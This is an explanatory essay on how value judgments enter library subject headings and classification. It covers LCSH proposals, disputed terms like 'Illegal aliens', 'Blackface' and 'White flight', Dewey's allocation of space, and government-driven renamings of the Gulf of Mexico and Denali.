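# Value judgments in AI-generated subject headings, tags and categories

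## What subject headings do and where judgment enters

A subject heading is a standard phrase that a library attaches to the record of a book, map or recording to say what the item is about. Most libraries take their headings from a controlled vocabulary, a maintained list of permitted headings with rules for using them. The main one for English-language cataloging is the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), which the Library of Congress has built up since 1898. LCSH contains roughly half a million headings, according to *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026).

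Choosing subject headings is slow, expert work, and software has begun to do some of it. OCLC, the nonprofit cooperative that runs the shared library catalog WorldCat, now offers an AI feature that suggests headings and class numbers for catalogers to accept or reject. Each suggested heading reflects the choices people made when they created it, as well as the program's choice to match it to a particular book. Facts and rules settle many of these choices, but others depend on what somebody values. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one book through the system.

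### From the cataloger's desk to the reader

*Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH* (2011), a training course from two American cataloging bodies, ALCTS and the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, uses Simon Winchester's *The Professor and the Madman* as an example. Before choosing any heading, the cataloger does subject analysis, which means deciding what the work is about. The cataloger skims the title page, contents, preface and jacket for the author's purpose and audience, then completes the sentence "This resource is about…". The course's answer is that the book is about the making of the *Oxford English Dictionary* and the parts played in it by the dictionary's editor, James Murray, and W.C. Minor, a contributor who was an inmate of an asylum.

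The cataloger next translates the book's topics into authorized headings, the forms of words that the vocabulary permits. Under "Asylums", the cataloger finds a pointer to the narrower heading "Psychiatric hospitals". A reference under "Dictionaries" directs the cataloger to "Encyclopedias and dictionaries" instead, and a note there sends works about the dictionaries of one language to a heading for that language, in this case "English language--Lexicography". The catalog already lists a book on the making of Samuel Johnson's dictionary under "English language--Lexicography--History--18th century". "Psychiatric hospitals" is a good way from Winchester's own wording, which includes "madman" in the title and "Criminal Lunatic Asylum" in the preface. The cataloger must also decide whether the asylum deserves a heading at all. The Library of Congress gives headings only to topics that make up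 at least 20% of a work, so the cataloger has to estimate whether Minor's confinement fills a fifth of Winchester's eleven chapters.

Other libraries find the finished record in WorldCat, export it and adapt it to their own catalogs. By OCLC's count, libraries and other contributors created 25.3 million new WorldCat records in fiscal year 2025, and libraries exported 45 million. The Library of Congress alone had supplied some 13.2 million original records by November 2020. Copying is so common that independent second opinions are scarce. Of 465,187 works that had subject headings at all three of Columbia, Harvard and Princeton, Tang found only 67,624, about one in seven, with records from three different cataloging agencies. One cataloger's choice, or a correction to it, can therefore reach readers in hundreds of places. Members can correct the shared copy, and OCLC's *Libraries provide the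 foundation* reports that they improved about 2.4 million records between July 2024 and June 2025. OCLC's *President’s Welcome* describes staff removing harmful headings from tens of thousands of records within hours.

At the far end is a reader who wants to know how English dictionaries came about and has never heard of Winchester. A search for the words "making" and "dictionary" brings up the book on Johnson, along with an illustrated dictionary of lacemaking. The heading brings up the Johnson book and its neighbors without the lace. It matters still more for titles that give no clue to their contents, and the training course has a fine collection of those, among them *Let's Rejoin the Human Race!* and *Above All, Don't Flush!*

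### The parts of an LCSH entry

A heading is the visible part of a longer entry, as the one for "Internet voting" shows. In 2003 the Library of Congress had a new book to catalog, R.M. Alvarez's *Point, Click, and Vote*, and no heading for its topic. The book met the rule that librarians call literary warrant, under which LCSH adds a heading only when published works need one. Staff checked two election websites and found four phrases in use. They made "Internet voting" the authorized heading and "Online voting" and "Web voting" cross-references, entries that lead from a term not used to the one that is. They then chose "Electronic voting" as the broader term, the heading under which the new one sits in the hierarchy. Each of these decisions could have been different. Someone more interested in who votes from home than in the machinery might have put the heading under absentee voting.

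Some entries also have a scope note, a short text saying what the heading covers. LCSH has two headings for methane in coal. "Firedamp" is for works on the combustible gas that forms in mines, and "Coalbed methane" is for works on the gas present in the coal itself. A note under each refers catalogers to the other where appropriate. The two headings cover the same chemical but reflect different interests a reader is likely to have in it.

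A subdivision follows a dash and narrows the heading. "Sociology--Research" covers one aspect of sociology, and "Brazil--History--To 1822" adds a topic and a period to a place. Nearly four in five of the headings Tang collected have at least one subdivision. Older guides also describe subdivisions for an item's form, such as "Periodicals", but the Library of Congress has decided to stop using these and is rewriting its manual.

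A class number, unlike a subject heading, gives a book its place on the shelf. The entry for "Internet voting" suggests JF1032, a position in the Library of Congress's classification. A printed book can stand in only one place, but it can have several headings; Columbia, Harvard and Princeton average between 2.6 and 2.9 per book. A free tag is a word that someone adds without consulting any list. Catalogs have a field for these too, called uncontrolled terms. Tags are quick to add and can reflect a change in usage the week it happens, but nothing connects "web voting" on one record with "online voting" on another.

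That connection is why controlled vocabularies exist and why they have to settle on one term. Western Libraries' *Subject Headings*, a guide for students, uses the example of animal protection. Authors write about cruelty to animals, mistreatment of animals or animal abuse, and LCSH groups them all under "Animal welfare". Columbia University Libraries add that headings distinguish words that look alike (a pen for writing, a pen for pigs), help readers find items with no searchable text, such as photographs and musical scores, and work across languages and libraries. A reader who learns the system once can use it in thousands of catalogs.

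These benefits depend on everyone using the same phrase, whichever phrase it is. This let Columbia replace one disputed term and 22 related ones on the screens readers see, as it described in 2021, while keeping the Library of Congress's headings underneath so that searches still worked as before. But someone still has to choose which phrase to display. The Library of Congress aims for current American usage, general words over technical ones, and neutral or unbiased wording on controversial topics. These aims can conflict, because the most common name for a thing is sometimes the one that the people concerned object to.

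### Three places for a value judgment

Plain errors are different from value judgments. Some exercises set by ALCTS and the Program for Cooperative Cataloging have one right answer. An encyclopedia that covers ballet, jazz, tap and ballroom goes under "Dance", because the rules normally allow separate headings for no more than three subtopics. "London (England)--Lighting" is malformed, and the correct version is "Street lighting--England--London". Other exercises have two acceptable answers. A 2003 book on Southeast European politics can go under the period from 1989 or under the twenty-first century, depending on the balance of its contents, and neither choice harms anyone.

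From here on, a value judgment means a choice that the facts of the item and the rules of the vocabulary leave open, and that people settle by what they think important, fair or proper to say. A rough test is whether two competent catalogers who have read the same book and know the same rules could still disagree about something that matters to readers or to the people described. The training course's examples for exercising objectivity include Thierry Meyssan's *The Big Lie*, whose subtitle calls the Pentagon plane crash of 2001 one "that never happened". One cataloger might follow the author's intent and place it with other books on the September 11 attacks. Another might add a heading for conspiracy theories so that readers know what they are getting. Both would be describing the book accurately, so greater accuracy, by a human or a machine, would not resolve the disagreement. A value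 judgment is not a fault in itself, since a cataloger who declines to choose leaves the book without a heading.

Value judgments can enter through the vocabulary, the assignment of a label to an item, and how someone later uses the label.

In the vocabulary, people decide whether a concept gets a heading, what to call it and what to place it under. Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity*. A librarian submits a proposal with evidence from a work in hand, the Library of Congress posts it for public comment, and its staff then accept it, return it for revision or reject it. They rejected "Water scarcity" in 2008, reasoning that the existing "Water-supply" required no judgment about how much water there was. The drawback is that some of the books given that heading are specifically about scarcity. Bailund and colleagues quote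 their co-author Tina Gross as saying that choosing the term for a topic "can never be free of bias". That sounds overstated for "Internet voting", but it is much harder to deny for terms that name groups of people, such as "People with disabilities", which was once "Handicapped" and before that "Cripples".

When catalogers assign headings, the vocabulary is fixed and they decide which of its headings fit the item. ALCTS and the Program for Cooperative Cataloging tell trainees to avoid personal value judgments, and the National Library of Medicine's *Objectivity* gives the library's own catalogers the same instruction in the same words. The next part of the trainees' course acknowledges that a cataloger's judgment draws on their knowledge and cultural background. These two statements are slightly at odds, but they are compatible if the first is an aim and the second a fact about the people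 pursuing it. The advice offers no way to check how much a cataloger's background has influenced the headings.

Judgment enters at a third point, when someone uses the heading, and that is often not whoever assigned it. The same heading can help a student find a book, help a library count what it owns on a topic, or help an official draw up a list of books to withdraw. Whoever acts on the heading decides whether everything that carries it should get the same treatment.

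It helps to keep the three apart, because a judgment made at one point tends to affect another. In an example from the training course, a cataloger has a long-term study of "career criminals". LCSH has no such heading and no cross-reference from the phrase. A search of the catalog turns up a similar book under "Recidivists", so that heading becomes the natural candidate. But a recidivist is someone who offends again, while a career criminal is someone who makes a living from crime. If the label fits badly, retraining the cataloger won't fix it, because the vocabulary lacks the right heading and the earlier record has made one person's workaround a precedent.

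### Whether a book has one subject

In *Subject (of documents)*, the information scientist Birger Hjørland disputes the assumption made so far in this account, that even subject analysis has a correct result to be found in the book. He sorts a century of theories into two groups. In content-oriented theories, a subject is inherent in the document, and he gives the 20% rule as an example of this view in practice. In request-oriented theories, people attribute a subject to a document to make certain uses of it easier, so the indexer asks which queries the document should answer.

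Hjørland gives the example of a book about Napoleon bought by a feminist library. The library presumably wants the book for its information about women in Napoleon's time, so its readers need a heading that mentions this, even if a general history library would have no use for one. A second example is "Studies in Crop Variation", a paper the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1921. Later readers have valued it far more for its contribution to experimental design and sampling than for its findings about crops. A heading based only on the title would have been correct, but it would have hidden the paper from most of the people who later needed it. Hjørland concludes that no subject label is neutral, since each one favors some uses of a document over others. Hjørland (1992), in *The Concept of ‘Subject’ in Information Science*, had already defined a document's subject as its "epistemological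 potentials", or roughly what it could contribute to somebody's knowledge.

This does not mean that any label is acceptable. In 1968 Patrick Wilson examined four ways of finding a document's subject, including asking what the author intended and counting the concepts and references in the text. He decided that none was sufficient and that the notion of a subject was indeterminate. Hjørland rejects that conclusion. Indexers can still ask whether a label makes the distinctions their library's users need, and they can use a stated policy to answer. He admits that indexing for a particular public costs much more than using shared records. The feminist library saves money if it copies the general record for its book on Napoleon, but that record won't show users why the library bought the book.

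The best figures on how far subject headings depend on judgment come from Tang, who compared the headings that Columbia, Harvard and Princeton had given to the same 465,187 works. Counting only the part before the first dash, all three libraries shared at least one heading for 93.3% of the works and had nothing in common for 0.2%. Their sets of headings were identical for only 39.4%. Tang infers that identifying a topic is largely objective but expressing it is substantially subjective. Copying does not explain the agreement, which was only four or five percentage points lower among works with records from three separate agencies.

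But these are three big American research libraries with the same rules, the same vocabulary and much the same readers. Hjørland's claim is about indexing for different purposes, and their purposes hardly differ. He also cites William Cooper's 1969 point that indexers who share a bad assumption will be consistently wrong. The two positions are closer than they look, because the main topic of an ordinary book in a general library is rarely in doubt. Purpose matters when indexers decide which second aspect gets a heading and how specific to make it, and when the library has its own public to serve.

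Labels used outside libraries work in much the same way. Medicine has MeSH for indexing research papers, and the European Union has EuroVoc. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Indexing Vocabulary* was used to label bills and policy papers. In 1991 it held just under 10,000 terms, of which 53% were approved and the rest were references to approved terms. The tags on a news site or the categories in a grants database are often simpler, but they too involve a list that someone drew up, a person or program that applies it, and someone who acts on the result. If the list has no scope notes, whoever applies a label also has to decide what it means.

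## How a heading can take a side

Complaints about subject headings usually concern the wording, since that is the part readers see. But people also choose where an entry sits in LCSH, how to define it, and which topics get no entry.

### The choice of word

The Library of Congress changed its heading for disabled people from "Cripples" to "Handicapped" and then to "People with disabilities". The first heading reduces them to an injury and the second to a condition, while the current one puts the word "people" first.

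In 1951, David Haykin, who ran the Library's subject cataloging, set out the traditional principle that a heading should be the word readers will look for, "if we know or can presume what the reader will look under". Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, traces the bias that critics found in LCSH to this principle. When a heading names a group of people, the choice of word depends on which reader the cataloger imagines, and the people the book is about may be readers too.

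Sanford Berman, an American librarian who had worked with the Library's headings in Zambia, argued on behalf of those readers in his 1971 book *Prejudices and Antipathies*. The book goes through LCSH headings for people, with an argument and a remedy for each. Tignor's *Critical Cataloging* reproduces part of the entry on "Idiocy" and "Idiot asylums", where Berman asks whether people "who suffer enough with the malady itself" must also put up with "superstition rooted slander". He proposed dropping both headings. LCSH already had "Mental deficiency" and "Psychiatric hospitals", though he thought "Mental retardation" might be better than "Mental deficiency".

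That last suggestion shows how a term a reformer offers as a courtesy can become an insult within a working lifetime. Lo's *Biases in Law Library Subject Headings* reports that the Library stopped using "Mental retardation" in 2018. The Library had already replaced "Mentally handicapped" with "People with mental disabilities" in 2001, when federal law still used the older terms.

Berman wanted some headings deleted without a substitute. *Contra Berman* (Durusau, 2010) quotes his verdict that "Jewish question" "richly merits deletion" and his demand that the Library cancel "Yellow peril" even as a cross-reference. Both phrases treat a people's existence as a problem for everyone else, and the Library has deleted both headings. But removing the cross-reference as well makes it harder for a student who finds "yellow peril" in an old newspaper and types it into the catalog to find books about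 it. A cross-reference can lead the student to those books without putting the phrase on any book's record.

Thomas Yeh, a librarian, asked the Library to replace "massacre" with "incident" in the part of its classification that deals with Native Americans. Eugene Frosio, its principal subject cataloger, defended the wording by saying that the Library called events by the names that "authorities in the field" used, polite or not. Marshall, in *LC labeling*, pointed out that the classification called Wounded Knee a massacre while the subject heading for it was "Wounded Knee Creek, Battle of, 1890". The Library would not have used both names if the authorities had settled the matter. Tina Gross, in an article for the American Historical Association, argues that the dominant perspective in LCSH has been that of the US government, which would explain the choice of "battle". But that perspective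 can shift. In 2021 the Library accepted a proposal to change "Tulsa Race Riot" to "Tulsa Race Massacre", as Columbia University Libraries noted.

Some reviewers disliked Berman's tone. Seymour Lubetzky called him "emotional, bitter and misplaced" for finding politics in a technical question. The Library nevertheless took much of his advice. Of the 225 headings he wanted to change, Knowlton found that by 2003 it had changed 88 almost exactly as he suggested and another 54 in part, and had left 80 alone. (The three counts fall slightly short of the total.)

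Instead of consulting experts or imagining readers, one can ask the people a heading describes. *Tackling Embedded Bias in Resource Descriptions through User Feedback and User-Driven Metadata* (Lake and Nicholson, 2025) reports a survey at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte in which 354 people answered questions about terms for their own groups. The 104 LGBTQIA+ respondents ranked LCSH's "Sexual minorities" well below "LGBTQ+ people", with average ranks of 3.2 and 1.5. The 42 Hispanic respondents preferred "Latino/a" (1.7) and "Hispanic" (2.1) to the newer "Latinx" (3.3), which one interviewee thought Americans had imposed from outside. Only about 2% of those invited replied, so the figures are better evidence of disagreement than of what either group as a whole would choose.

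### Placement and definition

People can agree on a heading's wording and still disagree about the rest of its entry, as they did with "Blackface". The librarians who proposed the heading placed it under the broader term "Racism in popular culture". Bailund and colleagues report that the Library of Congress accepted it but moved it to "Impersonation", which sits under "Acting", "Comedy" and "Imitation". Readers who browse down from "Racism in popular culture" will therefore miss the heading, while those who start from "Comedy" will find it among other kinds of performance.

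Blackface is both a kind of impersonation and a form of racism, so both placements are accurate. LCSH allows a heading more than one broader term ("Impersonation" itself has three), so the Library could have used both instead of removing the one that mentioned racism.

The Library also rewrote the scope note. The proposed note covered stereotyped portrayals of Black people, usually in parody or caricature "meant to insult, degrade or denigrate people of African descent". The published note covers "the caricature of Black people, generally by non-Black people", by means such as makeup, mannerisms and speech patterns. The revision has some merit, because a cataloger with a biography of a minstrel performer can tell that he wore the makeup but may not know what he meant by it. It also specifies who usually did the portraying, which the proposed note omitted. Bailund and colleagues object that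 the new wording hides the racism that defines the practice. A third version could have mentioned the racism without requiring the cataloger to determine a performer's intent.

Berman had found older cross-references of this kind, from "Rogues and vagabonds" to "Gipsies" and from "Criminal justice, administration of" to "Lynching". The second implied that lynching was part of the legal system. The Library has since removed both. It did not add a link that Berman wanted between "Capitalism" and "Poor", and a reader could reasonably take that proposal for his own politics. Tignor (2017), in *do it yourself feminism*, quotes Berman's admission that time, resources and "the author's own blindspots" limited his list.

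A classification also divides up space on the shelf. The Dewey Decimal Classification, devised in the nineteenth century, gives religion the numbers from 200 to 299. According to Olson (1998), in *Mapping Beyond Dewey's Boundaries*, Christianity had 80% of that section. In whole numbers, that would leave twenty for Judaism, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism, every other faith, and religion in general. Decimals can always make room for another book, but books on the crowded subjects need longer numbers to be equally specific. Olson also notes that American literature has its own section while all other literatures are grouped by language, and that early editions put the status of women between etiquette and outcast races.

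A defender of Dewey could reply that subjects with more books should get more space, and that the libraries he had in mind owned far more on Christianity than on Islam. Olson agrees that it would be irresponsible for a classification to ignore the published record, but she argues that publishing already favors the mainstream, so a scheme that follows it will pass the imbalance on. She compares this to the Mercator map, which makes Europe and North America look much larger than countries near the equator. She doesn't expect a new scheme to solve the problem, since every system leaves something out. Her own project linked terms from a feminist thesaurus to Dewey numbers, which gave readers another way into the old scheme.

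In a later book, *The power to name*, Olson (2002) extends the argument from space to names, claiming that people in a position to name things have power over how others perceive those things. A review essay, also titled *The Power to Name*, describes the book as a polemic and its original version as radical feminist deconstruction. That description may be fair, but the division of Dewey's 200s does not depend on anyone's theory.

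### Groups that get a label and groups that don't

Marshall, writing just after Berman's book came out, thought that attacking headings one at a time would miss the main problem. LCSH had "Jews as scientists" but no "Christians as scientists", and "Women as librarians" but no "Men as librarians". A book about Christian scientists went under "Scientists". Marshall concluded that the Library imagined its typical reader as white, Christian, male and straight, and treated everybody else as needing a qualifier. Such a list can express a judgment even if no single heading is rude, because it singles out some groups and not others.

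LCSH also singled out Jews, Catholics and, in the language of the time, Negroes as criminals. When Berman objected, a Library official replied that "Crime and criminals", subdivided by place, covered everyone else. Marshall answered that "Crime and criminals--Israel" is hardly equivalent to "Jewish criminals". Knowlton found that by 2003 the Library had added headings for Irish American, Italian American, Chinese American and several other kinds of criminals, but still had none for white criminals.

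Literary warrant is a good, innocent explanation for many individual gaps, because authors may write about women as librarians without ever writing about men as librarians. It does not explain the difference between "Kings and rulers" and "Queens", which Lo discusses, because there are plenty of books about monarchs of either sex. The words "and rulers" appear only in the heading for men. "Queens" covers both women who ruled and the wives of kings, so a reader who wants only the rulers has to sort them out.

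In *Representing Normal*, Drabinski points out that leaving the majority unnamed also makes it hard to study. A catalog with a heading for every minority and none for the majority can lead a reader to books about Jewish scientists, but it has no equally direct route to books about how being white or Christian has affected scientists' careers. Correcting the headings for minorities doesn't solve this problem.

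### Topics the Library declined to name

Some headings are missing because the Library of Congress rejected them. Bailund and colleagues reviewed its decisions on proposed headings from July 2005 to December 2024. Their main source was the monthly Summary of Decisions, which the Library describes as the official record of why it did not accept a proposal. They also drew on discussion among catalogers, and they grouped the rejections by the reasons the Library gave.

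The study argues for equity over neutrality, and its examples come from themes that interest its authors, mainly prejudice and the lives of marginalized groups. It doesn't count comparable proposals that succeeded, so it can't show how often bias leads to rejection. Columbia University Libraries point out that the Library of Congress accepts most proposals. The study is useful because it collects the reasons given for rejections, which anyone can check against the rest of LCSH.

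The dispute centers on H 204, an instruction sheet that the Library issued in 2017, after Congress had objected to its plan to drop "Illegal aliens". Under it, proposed headings should "employ neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". The word "neutral" appears nowhere else in the Library's manual, which does not define it. Bailund and colleagues argue that the two adjectives mean different things, since a neutral person takes no side and an unbiased one judges fairly. For example, the LCSH heading "Holocaust denial literature" is fair, but it takes a side against the books it describes.

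The Library preferred neutral headings before the rule existed, as its rejection of "Water scarcity" in 2008 shows. It suggested that catalogers could add "Water conservation" or "Water resources management" to "Water-supply" where needed, but neither means that there isn't enough water. A cataloger who assigned "Water scarcity" to a book on that subject would only be reporting the author's judgment of how much water is enough.

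The Library rejected "Zombie firms", "Banana republics", "Negative campaigning" and "Dive bars" out of the same wariness. This fits poorly with the claim that it uses neutrality to protect the powerful, since dive bars don't obviously involve power or oppression. The rejections suggest that the Library dislikes judgmental terms in general. That may still affect writing about injustice most, because the judgment is often the subject of the book.

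"White flight" is the fullest case. The African American Subject Funnel Project, a group of catalogers who submit proposals together, requested the heading in 2024 for Kevin Kruse's *White Flight*, which describes white residents leaving Atlanta neighborhoods as Black families bought homes there. The group cited two encyclopedias and Wikipedia to support the term, proposed "White exodus" as a cross-reference, and suggested "Migration, Internal", "Race relations" and "White people--Migrations" as broader terms.

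The Library refused. It wrote that it had no established pattern for combining "the topic of migration with the social reasoning for that migration", and that starting one, "particularly in this case", would go against H 204.

Catalogers replied on a public mailing list. One noted that H 204 also calls for the terminology people commonly use, and asked why "Great Migration, ca. 1914-ca. 1970" did not count as a pattern. Another pointed to "Amenity migration", for people who move to a place because it is pleasant to live in. The Library did not respond to the discussion or change its decision, although it uses the phrase "white flight" itself, as do the Supreme Court and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.

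The Library's concern about the word "flight" was reasonable, because the word assigns a motive. One of the encyclopedias defines white flight as a tendency to flee once the Black share of an area reaches a certain level, while the other describes a movement of white city dwellers to the suburbs after the Second World War. But the heading was for books about white flight, including any that dispute how much of the movement was flight. A cataloger who might hesitate to put it on a general history of suburbs would not have had to.

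The argument about patterns is weaker. "Amenity migration" is a good counterexample, though the Great Migration is a poor one because it is a dated event whose name gives no cause. Literary warrant might explain the lack of "Men as librarians", but it can't explain this gap, because the proposers had the book in hand. That leaves the phrase "particularly in this case", which the Library did not explain. Bailund and colleagues attribute it to discomfort with a term that calls out white racism. They may be right, but while they have good evidence that the stated reason fails, they have much less for this motive, which they infer from a short published decision. The Library had also already accepted "White privilege (Social structure)" in 2022, after rejecting white privilege twice.

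### The other reasons for refusal

The Library cites the lack of a pattern in many other rejections, and not always as a pretext. LCSH is easier to use when similar topics have similar headings, so that a reader who knows "Boating with dogs" can guess "Boating with cats". A new kind of heading can lead to more like it, so it makes sense to think before allowing the first. Still, every pattern started with a heading that had no precedent, and the Library has overlooked some precedents. In 2020 it rejected "White fragility", saying that LCSH had no headings that ascribe an emotion or personality trait to a specific ethnic group, although "Post-apartheid depression", which refers to the feelings of white Afrikaners, had been in LCSH for ten years.

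The Library also often rejects a heading because it overlaps with another, which is a reasonable concern, since two headings for the same thing split the books between them. It rejected "Slum clearance" for this reason, preferring "Urban renewal", though a family whose home was demolished might not think the two were the same. In 2014 it rejected "Food deserts" on the grounds that governments and organizations defined the term to suit their politics and that "Food security" already covered the idea. A cross-reference from "Food insecurity" does at least help readers who search for the problem, but a food desert is a place, and the heading "Food security" doesn't mention place.

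In 2017, the Library decided against a "Genocide denial" heading, arguing that a book about denying genocide is also a book about genocide. It instead created "Denialism", which catalogers can combine with the heading for a particular event. The arrangement is workable but uneven, because "Holocaust denial" and "Holodomor denial" (the Holodomor was the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s) keep their own headings as exceptions, and the Library has ruled out any more.

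The Library rejected the heading "Redlining" in 2024 for nearly the opposite reason. Redlining is the practice of denying loans or other services to neighborhoods because of who lives there. The Library found that it had occurred in many financial contexts and preferred more specific headings, such as "Discrimination in mortgage loans" and "Discrimination in credit cards". The first suits a book on mortgages. For a book on redlining as a whole, the cataloger can use "Discrimination in financial services", but that heading could equally apply to a bank that turned down women. Bailund and colleagues add that dividing the topic makes redlining look less systematic and leaves out the government's part in it.

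The Library sometimes worries that catalogers will misuse a heading. It rejected "Jim Crow laws" in 2019 partly for fear that they would assign it only to books with "Jim Crow" in the title. The fear is realistic, given how much cataloging starts from the title page, but LCSH can address it with a scope note. The Library has also fixed headings that catalogers did misuse. "Romance literature" meant literature in languages such as French and Spanish, but catalogers assigned it to love stories. The Library renamed it "Romance-language literature" and now has "Romance fiction" for love stories.

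The claim that a topic is too specialized is harder to defend. In 2011 the Library objected that "Butch/femme (Gender identity)" was too narrow for a general vocabulary, but it accepted "Butch and femme (Lesbian culture)" the next year. LCSH also contains "Church work with cowgirls" and "Madagascar hissing cockroaches as pets", so the Library does not object to narrow headings in general.

The strongest of the Library's reasons is labor. In 2020 it declined to change "Juvenile delinquents" to "Juvenile prisoners" because its staff could not examine every record that carried the old heading. Bailund and colleagues treat this as a way of keeping biased language in place, and the Library has made large changes since, including "Slaves" to "Enslaved persons" in 2023. But that change gave the same people a new name, so a program could make it throughout a catalog. Not every juvenile delinquent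 is in prison, so somebody would have to look at each book and decide which heading fits. The Library could have used the new heading for new books only, but readers would then have had to search under both.

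## When governments intervene in the vocabulary

In the disputes described so far, catalogers made proposals and the Library of Congress ruled on them. But the Library is a government agency funded by Congress, and in 2016 members of Congress fought to keep "Illegal aliens" in LCSH. For place names, the Library generally follows a federal board under the Secretary of the Interior, and in 2025 and 2026 two presidential orders led the Library to change its headings for the Gulf of Mexico, Denali and Lake Ontario.

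### Seven years over "Illegal aliens"

"Aliens" is one of the oldest headings in LCSH. The Library added "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 because authors used that phrase for people living in a country unlawfully, and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993.

In 2013 Melissa Padilla, a Dartmouth undergraduate who had once been undocumented, came across the heading while doing research. She objected that its effect was to "criminalize the choices our parents made", according to *Providing alternative subject headings for controversial Library of Congress subject headings* (2019), a discussion paper by the Alliance Cataloging Standing Group, a group of catalogers from a consortium of academic libraries. In 2014 a student group, with help from Dartmouth's librarians, asked the Library to change the heading to "Undocumented immigrants".

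The Library refused, saying that the two phrases did not mean the same thing, since many of the people concerned have documents of some kind and not all intend to immigrate. A student who overstays a visa, for example, has a passport and may plan to go home. The Library added that the legal reference works it relied on, such as *Black's Law Dictionary*, used "illegal aliens".

After the American Library Association took up the students' request in January 2016, the Library called a meeting of its law catalogers, its law library and the Congressional Research Service. In March it announced that it now agreed "illegal aliens" had become pejorative, but still considered "Undocumented immigrants" inaccurate. Books on the topic would instead get two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", so that LCSH would describe an act as unauthorized rather than a person. The Library would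 also drop "Aliens", partly because the word can mean beings from another planet. *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’*, by Rojas, put the number of records to revise at about 6,900. That is a small fraction of the millions the Library has supplied, but its spokeswoman pointed out that thousands of local libraries rely on its records.

Congress reacted within weeks. The House subcommittee responsible for the Library's budget discussed the heading at length on April 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2017). On May 16, Senators Ted Cruz and Jeff Sessions and two Texas representatives asked the acting Librarian of Congress in a letter to restore "Illegal aliens". Price published the letter in *Library of Congress Releases Page For the Public to Comment* (2016) and reported that the Library had opened a public survey on the change that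 would run until July 20.

Accounts differ on what the House did next. Ros, in *The Bias Hiding in Your Library*, writes that it overturned the decision by ordering the Library to keep the old term, to match the language of federal law. The Alliance Cataloging Standing Group describes a provision of June 10 in the Library's funding bill that would have required the old wording. But in the Congressional Record (2016) for June 9, Representative Joaquin Castro, who opposed the language, says it was in the committee's report on the bill. Such a report tells an agency what the committee wants but is not law. Two Republicans went further and submitted an amendment forbidding the replacement. The House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 5325—Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017* lists the amendment as submitted but not as cleared for debate.

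None of these steps was a law, but they came from the people who set the Library's budget, and the Library put its plan aside. "Illegal aliens" was still the authorized heading in late 2019.

By then at least 30 libraries, library systems and consortia had added "Undocumented immigrants" to their own catalogs. The University of Colorado Boulder kept the official heading, added the local one beside it, and ran a monthly script to catch new records. Yale also kept both, while Bard College replaced the official heading. The Alliance Cataloging Standing Group was unsure whether to follow. One member feared a slippery slope, and noted that somebody would have to remember to undo the work if the Library ever acted. Another had recently needed to explain to a colleague why a book about Myanmar carried the heading "Burma". infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings*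 (2021) notes that Harvard and Berkeley had also dropped the term "illegal aliens" by the spring of 2021.

On November 12, 2021, the Library replaced the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) praised the decision and called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing". The 2016 plan had proposed "Unauthorized immigration" for the second heading, so the final version kept the word "illegal" but applied it to the act rather than to people.

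### The case for the legal term

There was a respectable case for keeping "Illegal aliens". Readers who work with statutes and court decisions will see the phrase there and may well search for it. The Library's first duty is to Congress, which writes those statutes. The phrase also identified people by the legal status the books were about, without implying anything about their documents or plans. And if a library changes its wording during an election-year argument over immigration, many people will think it has joined in, whatever its reasons.

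However, the phrase's tone had changed since 1980. The Associated Press, whose style many American newspapers follow, announced in 2013 that it would no longer call any person illegal, so readers who started from the news were less likely to search for the old term. Federal law is also a poor guide to whether a word is insulting, and the Library had dropped "Mentally handicapped" before federal law changed. Catalogers outside the United States also use LCSH, and American statutes have no special standing there.

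The argument from precision mostly counts against "Undocumented immigrants", the term the students wanted. It gives much less support to "Illegal aliens", because "illegal immigration" conveys the same legal fact about what someone did. But the 2021 solution makes searching harder. "Noncitizens" also covers tourists, foreign students and people on temporary work visas, so a reader who wants books about undocumented people must combine two headings, whereas the old heading, though harsher, led to the right books in one step. The combination will also bring up a book on what legal residents think of illegal immigration.

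Elected representatives arguably have a better claim than library staff to settle a politically charged term in a list that taxpayers fund. But the members of Congress who intervened were responding to one country's politics, while the staff had consulted lawyers and catalogers and weighed several alternatives. In June 2016 the American Library Association passed a resolution supporting the Library's professional process, even though the Library had rejected the term the association preferred. The American Library Association (2021) reaffirmed that position five years later.

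### The Gulf of Mexico and Denali

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order renaming the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and restoring the name Mount McKinley to Denali, in Alaska. The order was directed at the Interior Department, which houses the US Board on Geographic Names and its work of standardizing place names for federal use. The order did not mention subject headings, but under instruction sheet H 690 in the Library's manual, catalogers are supposed to prefer the Board's names, so the headings were likely to change too.

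Violet Fox, a cataloger at Northwestern University, calls the outcome unsurprising but the speed astonishing. She explains in *Library of Congress* (Fox, 2026) and an earlier post that the Library normally allows three weeks for comments, and that even a simple revision usually takes a few months. This time it announced 45 revisions on the morning of February 18 and closed comments the same day. The list was dated February 13. Catalogers in earlier time zones had no chance to reply, although their catalogs would change too.

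Most of the revisions followed from the gulf's new name. In the Library of Congress (2025) list, "Bottlenose dolphin--Behavior--Mexico, Gulf of" becomes "Bottlenose dolphin--Behavior--America, Gulf of", and the heading for the area's Second World War campaigns changes the same way. The old names remain as cross-references. Mount McKinley alone has 47, including "Denali, Mount" and many other spellings from Alaska Native languages and Russian. A reader who types "Gulf of Mexico" can still reach the right books if the catalog's software uses cross-references, but not all of it does, as one of the Alliance's catalogers complained in 2019.

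The American Library Association's Subject Analysis Committee sent an objection, which *Name Changes for Gulf of Mexico & Mount Denali* (2025), a cataloger's blog post, reproduces in full. The committee argued that the new name for the gulf was less than a month old and had no literary warrant, while the old one had been used for centuries. It added that the Library's guidelines for Indigenous headings call for consulting the people described, and that many Indigenous Alaskans opposed the return to "McKinley".

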